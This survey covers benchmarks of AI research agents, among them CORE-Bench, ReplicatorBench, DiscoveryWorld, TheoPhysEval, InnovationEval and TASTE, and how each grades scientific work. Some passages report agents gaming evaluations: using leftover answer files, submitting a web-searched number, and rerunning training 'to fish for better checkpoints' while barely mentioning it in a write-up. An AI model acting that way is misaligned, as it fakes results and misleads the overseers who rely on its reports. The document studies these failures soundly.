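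Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then read the recordings of the best agents. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and shortcuts in 20. The shortcuts let an agent find the answer in a file left over from an earlier run without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

The corrected version has 39 tasks, and agents have saturated it too. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 solved only 51.3% in the same scaffold but up to 97.4% in OpenAI's Codex. In one failed CORE-Agent run, broken links had left the data folder empty, and GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right number, a grader that checks only the answer would have passed it.

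Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to other fields, with 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science. Two set-ups of Codex solved all 19.

They then ran a small randomized experiment to test whether an agent helps people do this work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted sessions did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. But the participants also co-wrote the study. They had no verified answers to check against, so the experiment measured speed and not accuracy.

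### Replicating a claim with new data

Replication is a harder test of a claim, because it uses new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) contains 39 claims from economics, psychology, sociology and related fields that human teams had already tried to replicate. Twenty met the criteria the teams had set in advance, and 19 did not. Including failed replications fills a gap in CORE-Bench, where an agent never has to conclude that a published result doesn't hold up.

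The benchmark gives credit for each stage separately:

| Stage | What the agent does | Checkpoints | Possible marks | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Records 24 facts about the claim, data and methods | 936 | 0 to 3 | 63.7 out of 100 |
| Data search | Finds the new data on the web | 86 | Right or wrong source | Found all the data for 3 of 19 studies |
| Design | Fills in a 30-item research plan | 1,170 | 0 or 3 | 79.4 out of 100 |
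| Execution | Sets up the software, then runs and debugs the analysis | 390 | 0 or 1 | 95.1 out of 100 |
| Interpretation | Compares the results with the original study's | 507 | 0 to 3 | 91.3 out of 100 |
| Verdict | Decides whether the claim met the criteria | 39 | Right or wrong | 76.9% |

Most of the 3,128 checkpoints are the same 77 items repeated for each of the 39 studies.

GPT-4o grades the written stages. For extraction, it compares the agent's answers with those of human annotators. For the plan and the interpretation, it uses the human replication team's documents as a reference. For the execution stage, it has no reference and reads the agent's logs to check whether the code ran properly.

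A human annotator, scored the same way against two other annotators, got 71.3 on extraction. So 100 isn't a realistic target, and GPT-5, at 63.7, was only 7.6 points behind the human.

Finding the data was the weakest stage. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 of the 19 studies whose data were on the web, but every required source for only three. The benchmark then supplies the correct data, so a failed search doesn't affect the later stages. This makes it easier to see where an agent goes wrong, but it also means that none of the scores measures how often an agent could replicate a study from beginning to end. GPT-5 would have done so much less often than 76.9% of the time.

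The agents' verdicts were less impressive than their execution scores. GPT-5 judged 30 of the 39 claims correctly, o3 26 and GPT-5-mini only 19, while answering "criteria met" every time would have been right for 20 (51.3%). With so few studies, the margin of error for GPT-5 is about 13 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents could run an analysis successfully and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example because they had departed from the plan or mistranslated the original code into Python.

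All four models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

### Running machine-learning experiments

Machine learning has more benchmarks of experimental work than most fields, because an agent can run the experiments on the same computer where it writes the code. MLE-bench and MLGym let the agent change a program, run it and try again. As *InquiTree* points out, these benchmarks mostly score how far the agent improves a single number, such as a model's accuracy.

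PaperBench is closer to ordinary research. The agent gets only the text of a paper from a 2024 machine-learning conference and has to write the code and reproduce the results. An LLM judge checks 8,316 requirements across 20 papers and combines them into a score, so an agent that implements a method correctly but never finishes the experiments gets partial credit.

AstaBench includes SUPER-Expert, in which agents set up and run experiments from published papers, and two versions of E2E-Bench. In E2E-Bench, the agent carries out a software project from planning the experiment to writing the final report, and an LLM judge grades the report and the code.

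### Forming and testing a hypothesis

Unlike most of the benchmarks above, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) requires the agent to work out which method to use. The agent explores a simulated planet laid out as a grid, where it picks up objects, uses instruments and talks to colonists. The 120 tasks cover eight themes, including finding out why colonists fall ill after eating local food and working out which nutrients a plant needs. Each theme has three levels of difficulty, and each level has five variations with different solutions.

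In the normal version of the Reactor Lab theme, the agent has four "quantum crystals" and must start a reactor for each by tuning the reactor to the crystal's frequency. The agent knows two of the frequencies. The other two depend on one of five properties, such as density, temperature or size, which the agent can measure in the laboratory next door.

In one variation, the property is density. Suppose that the two crystals with known frequencies have densities of 2 and 5, and frequencies of 294 and 582. (The densities are invented, but the resulting formula is the one in the benchmark.) The agent can then calculate:

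slope = (582 − 294) ÷ (5 − 2) = 96

constant = 294 − 96 × 2 = 102

frequency = 96 × density + 102

If the other crystals have densities of 3 and 4, their frequencies should be 390 and 486. The agent sets the reactors to these frequencies and checks whether they start.

That last step is necessary because the measurements alone may not show which property matters. A straight line fits any two points, so if the two known crystals also differ in temperature, a formula based on temperature will fit them just as well as one based on density. The agent has to treat density as a hypothesis and test its predictions on the reactors.

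DiscoveryWorld gives three separate scores: whether the agent completed the task, how many useful steps it took, and whether it can state what it discovered. The table applies these scores to two invented agents. The careful agent measures everything but makes an arithmetic mistake. The guessing agent never uses an instrument and tries one frequency after another until the reactors start.

| Item | Points available | Careful agent | Guessing agent |
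|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up each crystal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Used each instrument on at least one crystal | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured the density of each crystal | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Changed the frequency of the two unknown reactors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set both to the correct frequency | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Started the reactors | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Steps taken, total** | **21** | **17** | **12** |
| **Completed the task** | Yes or no | No | Yes |
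| Stated that frequency depends on density | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stated the correct formula | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Knowledge, total** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

(Jansen and colleagues print a total of 25 points for the steps, but the items in their scorecard add up to 21.)

A success rate alone would rank the guessing agent first, although the careful agent did better science. The simulator calculates the first two scores automatically, because it records every object and action. GPT-4o marks the knowledge questions one at a time with a 1 or 0, using the task description and the agent's written notes. It doesn't see the experiments, so it can check whether the agent stated the right formula but not whether the agent had good evidence for it.

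Some human scientists also resorted to guessing. Jansen and colleagues hired 11 scientists with a master's degree or a doctorate and gave them up to an hour for each task. In the normal Reactor Lab task, 60% of them started the reactors, but their average knowledge score was only 36%. Some who got stuck on tasks like this tried every possible frequency.

The scientists completed an average of 66% of the tasks across the normal and hardest levels. The best of three agents, all based on GPT-4o, completed 18% at each of these levels and 38% at the easy level. No agent completed a Reactor Lab task at any level, although they earned 38% to 51% of the points for useful steps.

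Jansen and colleagues conclude that the agents could handle many parts of the scientific process but couldn't put them together. That may be right, but some failures had little to do with science. In a separate set of simple tests, the agents had to walk through a house and pick up a flag at the end. The best agent succeeded 20% of the time and the other two never did. The main tasks made navigation easier by letting agents teleport to important places, but poor navigation probably still lowered their scores.

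There appear to be no published DiscoveryWorld scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest substitute is *Unsatz* (November 2026), which has 80 simulated worlds in 20 domains. The agent has to make its discovery without being given an ansatz, which is an assumed mathematical form for a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Higher spending didn't explain the lead, since DeepSeek's and Kimi's agents used almost as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra but solved about a third as many worlds. The leaders were also less consistent than their totals suggest, since a second attempt at the same world had the same outcome only 78% of the time.

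*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) also tests whether models can run informative experiments. Other benchmarks test only the ideas stage of research. In IdeaBench and Idea2Plan, a model proposes a research direction or writes a plan, but nobody carries it out. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests whether models can judge the ideas of others.

### Solving a calculation in theoretical physics

The highest scores on research-level problems come from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 problems from current research with unpublished answers. They estimate that without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer.

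One problem concerns the Page time, the point at which information should begin to emerge from an evaporating black hole. A published paper calculated it for a certain type of black hole in five dimensions, and the agent must do the same for four. It has to find the paper, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. This took one of the paper's co-authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents reused the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

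The graders compare numbers. If the answer to a problem was a formula, Chandra and colleagues added specific values so that the agent would have to calculate a result that it couldn't easily guess. This avoids the need for an LLM judge, but it also means that nobody marks the reasoning. Each agent attempted the problems once with web access and once without:

| Agent | Correct with web access | Correct without |
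|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web access cost $116, or $2.33 per problem. Web access made little difference to any of the agents, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature.

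GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the reference answers. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, GPT-6 Astra's answers turned out to be right. As in SWE-bench Verified, some apparent failures were caused by faults in the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra got only one problem wrong, and the other agents got it wrong too. The task is to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Many equations could fit, and the solution involves reading the problem's wording a little loosely. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to work out the physics behind imprecise data.

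Chandra and colleagues asked the specialists for the hardest problems they could think of, so these results don't depend on a selection of easy ones. They also kept problems that agents could solve, whereas Terminal-Bench-Science rejects them, which partly explains why the two benchmarks' early scores were so different. Still, most of the problems are variations on published calculations, and some specialists had used AI to help solve them, so some answers may have leaked.

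### Why is choosing the question a different test?

An agent given the Page time problem can assume that the quantity exists, that the problem contains enough information to calculate it, and that a known method will probably work. It can also tell when to stop, because the problem specifies the result needed. The physicist who wrote the problem had to establish all of this first and decide that the four-dimensional case was worth a day's work.

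Chandra and colleagues describe a calculation like this as a late stage of research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, decide what to ask about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler question that is still interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are poor at changing direction in this way, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers say they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

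An agent can be better than any human at answering questions people have set, even very hard ones, without being good at finding questions itself. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which is far harder than anything in *TheoPhysEval*. But people had chosen that problem decades earlier and agreed on what would count as a solution. A score of 49 out of 50 on such questions doesn't show whether an agent can choose good ones. Testing that needs a different kind of grader, because there is no correct question to compare the agent's choice with.

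### Where is coverage thin?

A few benchmarks are meant to cover the whole research process. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) has 40 tasks in ten fields, in which agents try to rediscover published findings. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged only 21.5 points in June 2026. AutoResearchEval, from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), covers six stages of research in seven fields. *ARAC* (2026) lists other benchmarks, including AutoResearchBench for literature search and ARC-Bench for the steps from research to writing. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), there are also benchmarks for peer review and for authors' replies to reviewers.

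| Stage | Benchmarks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | IdeaBench, Idea2Plan, *Proof of Time* | Models propose or judge ideas without carrying them out |
| Finding and reading papers | PaperFindingBench, LitQA2, ScholarQA-CS2, AutoResearchBench | Ai2's tests are mostly in computer science and biology |
| Designing experiments and testing hypotheses | DiscoveryWorld, *Unsatz*, *Causal Discovery Bench* | Mostly simulated worlds |
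| Collecting physical data | None of these | No laboratory work or fieldwork |
| Running machine-learning experiments | MLE-bench, MLGym, PaperBench, SUPER-Expert | Well covered, but only one field |
| Analysing data | *ScienceAgentBench*, DiscoveryBench, Terminal-Bench-Science | Someone else has set the goal |
| Theoretical calculation | TheoPhysEval | One field, and only the final answer counts |
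| Reproducing results | CORE-Bench, PaperBench | Only results known to be reproducible |
| Replicating claims | ReplicatorBench | Only social and behavioural sciences, and the new data are supplied |
| Complete projects | E2E-Bench, ResearchClawBench, AutoResearchEval, ARC-Bench | Few tasks, and mostly rediscovery or software |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found a similar imbalance in 26 systems that researchers have built. Most automate running and analysing experiments, while fewer use the results to decide what to do next.

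*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* argues that coverage is uneven across fields because developers favour subjects in which a computer can easily check the answer. Computer science has the most benchmarks. Biology has several, including GeneBench Pro and LifeSciBench, on which OpenAI reports scores of 37.1% and 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The Earth sciences have only eight of Terminal-Bench-Science's 70 tasks. Chemistry and physics tasks mainly involve calculations, simulations and existing data sets. Few benchmarks cover ecology and other sciences that depend on fieldwork, and none seem to cover historical research.

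The largest gap is physical work. These benchmarks don't test whether an agent can grow cells, synthesize and purify a compound, align a laser, dissect an animal or collect soil samples. They also don't test whether it can recruit volunteers and run an experiment on them. About half of the studies in ReplicatorBench are experiments of that kind, but human teams had already collected the data, and Nguyen and colleagues leave experimental replication to future benchmarks.

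Laboratory robots could do some of this work, and Jansen and colleagues mention earlier systems that ran real experiments in chemistry and genetics. They chose a simulation because real experiments are expensive and often impractical. Measuring a soil sample takes one command in DiscoveryWorld, whereas in a laboratory someone has to prepare the sample, keep it from being contaminated and notice when the spectrometer needs recalibrating.

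## Why is scientific discovery harder to benchmark than bug fixing or diagnosis?

SWE-bench can grade a patch because programmers have already fixed the bug, and AgentClinic can grade a diagnosis because each case file names the disease. A new scientific finding has no answer key. Suppose an agent proposes that a certain gene helps wheat survive drought. This is a discovery only if biologists don't already know it, and in that case nobody can grade the proposal until someone has tested it by growing wheat.

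### Has discovery had less attention?

In the benchmarks that AI companies advertised up to March 2025, it clearly had. Zhu and colleagues sorted the 17 agent benchmarks they studied by ability:

| Ability | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 8 |
| Interacting with an environment, such as a website | 4 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 |
| Mathematics | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 |
| General assistance | 1 |
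| Natural science | 0 |

The three benchmarks closest to research (FrontierMath, MLE-bench and RE-Bench) use problems with a known answer or a score to improve. The longer list of 78 benchmarks includes science questions, such as those in ProtocolQA on laboratory methods, but a model can answer them without acting in an environment.

This count covers only the benchmarks that companies chose to publicize. The 17 don't include ScienceAgentBench or DiscoveryWorld, both from 2024. By late 2026, it is hard to call the subject neglected, since researchers released at least six benchmarks of "research taste", the judgement of which questions and methods are worth pursuing, between August and November. For example, *rTaste* (2026) tests judgement in the early stages of a project, and *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) had ten models assess 300 papers from six disciplines.

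Evidence on whole research projects is still scarce. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 selected studies of automated AI research. Twelve used tasks that a program or a language model could score, and only three had people review the agents' work.

### An answer key with a short life

A new discovery can serve as an answer key until it enters the next models' training data. Epoch AI relied on this in a test called InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Each agent got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. It had to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch then compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that the models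 hadn't seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

The grader only compares the agent's improvement over an existing method with the improvement humans made, so it doesn't have to judge whether an idea is good. If the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO, the human method, scored 60 (invented figures), an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the human gain.

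GPT-5.6 Sol did achieve 15%, apparently by copying older methods. The figure is 35% if we ignore that Sol's method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

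The test soon went out of date. By the time Epoch published, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra even searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". SWE-bench has the same problem, but its developers can collect new bugs every week. A benchmark of discoveries needs a good discovery so recent that no model has been trained on it.

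Even the models with knowledge of the paper did not match its result. An agent can therefore fail this test even with the right idea, because it must also make the idea work.

The human standard is also demanding, because researchers publish the methods that worked. Nobody knows how many human teams would match SDPO with one try and the same computing budget. The agents' results were well below those of a good paper, but may have been no worse than those of a typical attempt.

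*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test built from 21 biology results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This avoids memorized answers and needs no new experiments, but it doesn't test whether a model can come up with a hypothesis, and 21 results are too few to separate models of similar ability. In another OpenAI test, EUREKA-Bench, models develop prediction methods for biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately, so an agent can't get full credit for copying a method that works.

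Later papers can also serve as the answer key. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature up to 2025, then scored the proposals by how closely they matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to use.

One objection is that a brilliant idea nobody else had would score badly. In a blinded review, experts gave the worst ratings to the proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. This is some evidence that such proposals deserve low scores, although reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar ideas too.

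### How much of the problem is cost?

The tests for a software fix often run in minutes, while research projects take much longer and cost more. Attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost under $2 each on average. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 in model fees for each research project and spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' records. OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark of AI development, includes example tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. On a single chip, the longest would take more than two years. Few developers can afford to repeat such tasks often enough to get a precise success rate.

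Cost can't be the whole explanation. Many machine-learning experiments are cheap, yet the agent's task in that field's benchmarks is mostly to improve a metric that someone else has chosen. These benchmarks lack a way to grade the rest of the research.

### Asking the people who did the research

Kirgis and colleagues used expert reviewers instead of an answer key to evaluate an agent's research. They took the central question of each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. The agent had six days to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and one of the original authors reviewed the result.

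The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal would work after a few had failed.

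Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents' own AI reviewer had never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to its criticism by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question in Codex, made many of the same mistakes, so OpenClaw is unlikely to be their main cause.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Still, a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected both papers too, since they exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified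 them.

The AI reviewers spotted many of the faults the human experts later named, so a model might be able to grade research it can't yet do. But both papers in the test were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

### How often do experts agree?

Expert grading works best if another expert would usually reach the same verdict. NeurIPS tested for this agreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

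*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often researchers agreed about AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, the figure was 68% for judgements that a researcher had made with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

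Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, so the 92 pairs in the benchmark are the clear cases. OpenAI made a similar trade-off when it dropped vague issues from SWE-bench Verified. In research, though, good judgement may matter most in the disputed cases.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs. It agreed with them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

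Most other models were close to chance. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that, in a November rerun, two newer models were also near chance and one was below it. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the benchmark can show a large gap between models and experts but not small improvements.

Being good at coding doesn't guarantee good judgement either. On the benchmark in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which covers long tasks in general, GPT-5.5 came second, although it was eighth of 11 models on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek V4 Flash came tenth, although it was fifth on Verified. With so few models, however, the true correlation between the two benchmarks could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.89.

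### Why is mathematics the exception?

A computer can grade a mathematical proof without an answer key, even if nobody has seen the proof before. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The check takes little computation, and experts don't have to agree that the argument is convincing. If nobody had solved the problem before, a model can't have memorized the solution.

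Some of AI's most impressive discoveries have come in this field. Chandra and colleagues report, for example, that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

The same check can serve as a reward in training, so agents are likely to improve fastest in the fields where benchmarks are easiest to build. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that a reliable judge of quality in AI research could drive rapid progress there through reinforcement learning.

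Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, and to judge whether the theorem is important or trivial.

### Are real discoveries better evidence than benchmarks?

An AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem can make benchmarks seem unnecessary. Nobody knew the answer in advance, and external validity isn't in doubt because the proof is the useful work itself. One verified example shows that AI can make a major discovery, which no score from a simulated planet could show.

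A list of successes gives much less information about how often AI succeeds or how much help it needs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the accepted ones. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, an early system, did report all three of its manuscripts, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major conference on language research, but people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

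OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why it helps to know how many problems a model attempted. Retraction Watch reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them (372 ÷ 4,000). Using the number of manuscripts instead of the number of problems would inflate this to 18%.

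A 9% success rate is remarkable for unsolved problems, but its practical value depends on how easily people can recognize the failures. It is useful to a mathematician if a computer rejects the bad proofs, but a biologist who had to test 11 ideas in the laboratory to find one that worked would spend most of the money on failures.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes an earlier rough count by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which AI had helped to solve about fifty problems and some six hundred remained. Tao said AI was good at "knocking off the easiest" ones. That description is now out of date, because the Navier–Stokes problem was certainly not easy. But his figures show why we should count unsolved problems as well as solved ones.

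### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They cite the rejected papers from the Kirgis study, which all three co-wrote. That study is evidence of a gap, but one round of experiments can't show that it is growing.

Epoch AI has independent evidence that high benchmark scores don't carry over fully to less tidy work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch's own tasks, such as planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two newer models also fell short of the standard for an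 employee, although they top Epoch's capabilities index.

One reply is that much open-ended research consists of parts that a computer can score, and that AI is improving very quickly at those. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on "experimental research taste". According to an analysis cited in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), this ability has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

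Agents have produced useful research this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure in AI models, including deception. The best methods reduced these failures significantly. Public benchmarks already measured the failures, so the agents had scores to improve. But people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, as the LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*.

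Hall and Myers' benchmark suggests that choosing a question is harder than designing a study. The newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* seems to show the opposite, since its models found suitable directions but struggled with concrete approaches. Both results can be right because a model does well on directions in *IdeaTaste* if it chooses what a field is already working on, while Hall and Myers looked for questions better than a leading scholar's.

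How much the gap matters depends on how much of research is open-ended. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the Kirgis study, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If it does 95% of the work at that speed, the project goes about 17 times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research, so this calculation can't yet show how much the gap would slow that development.
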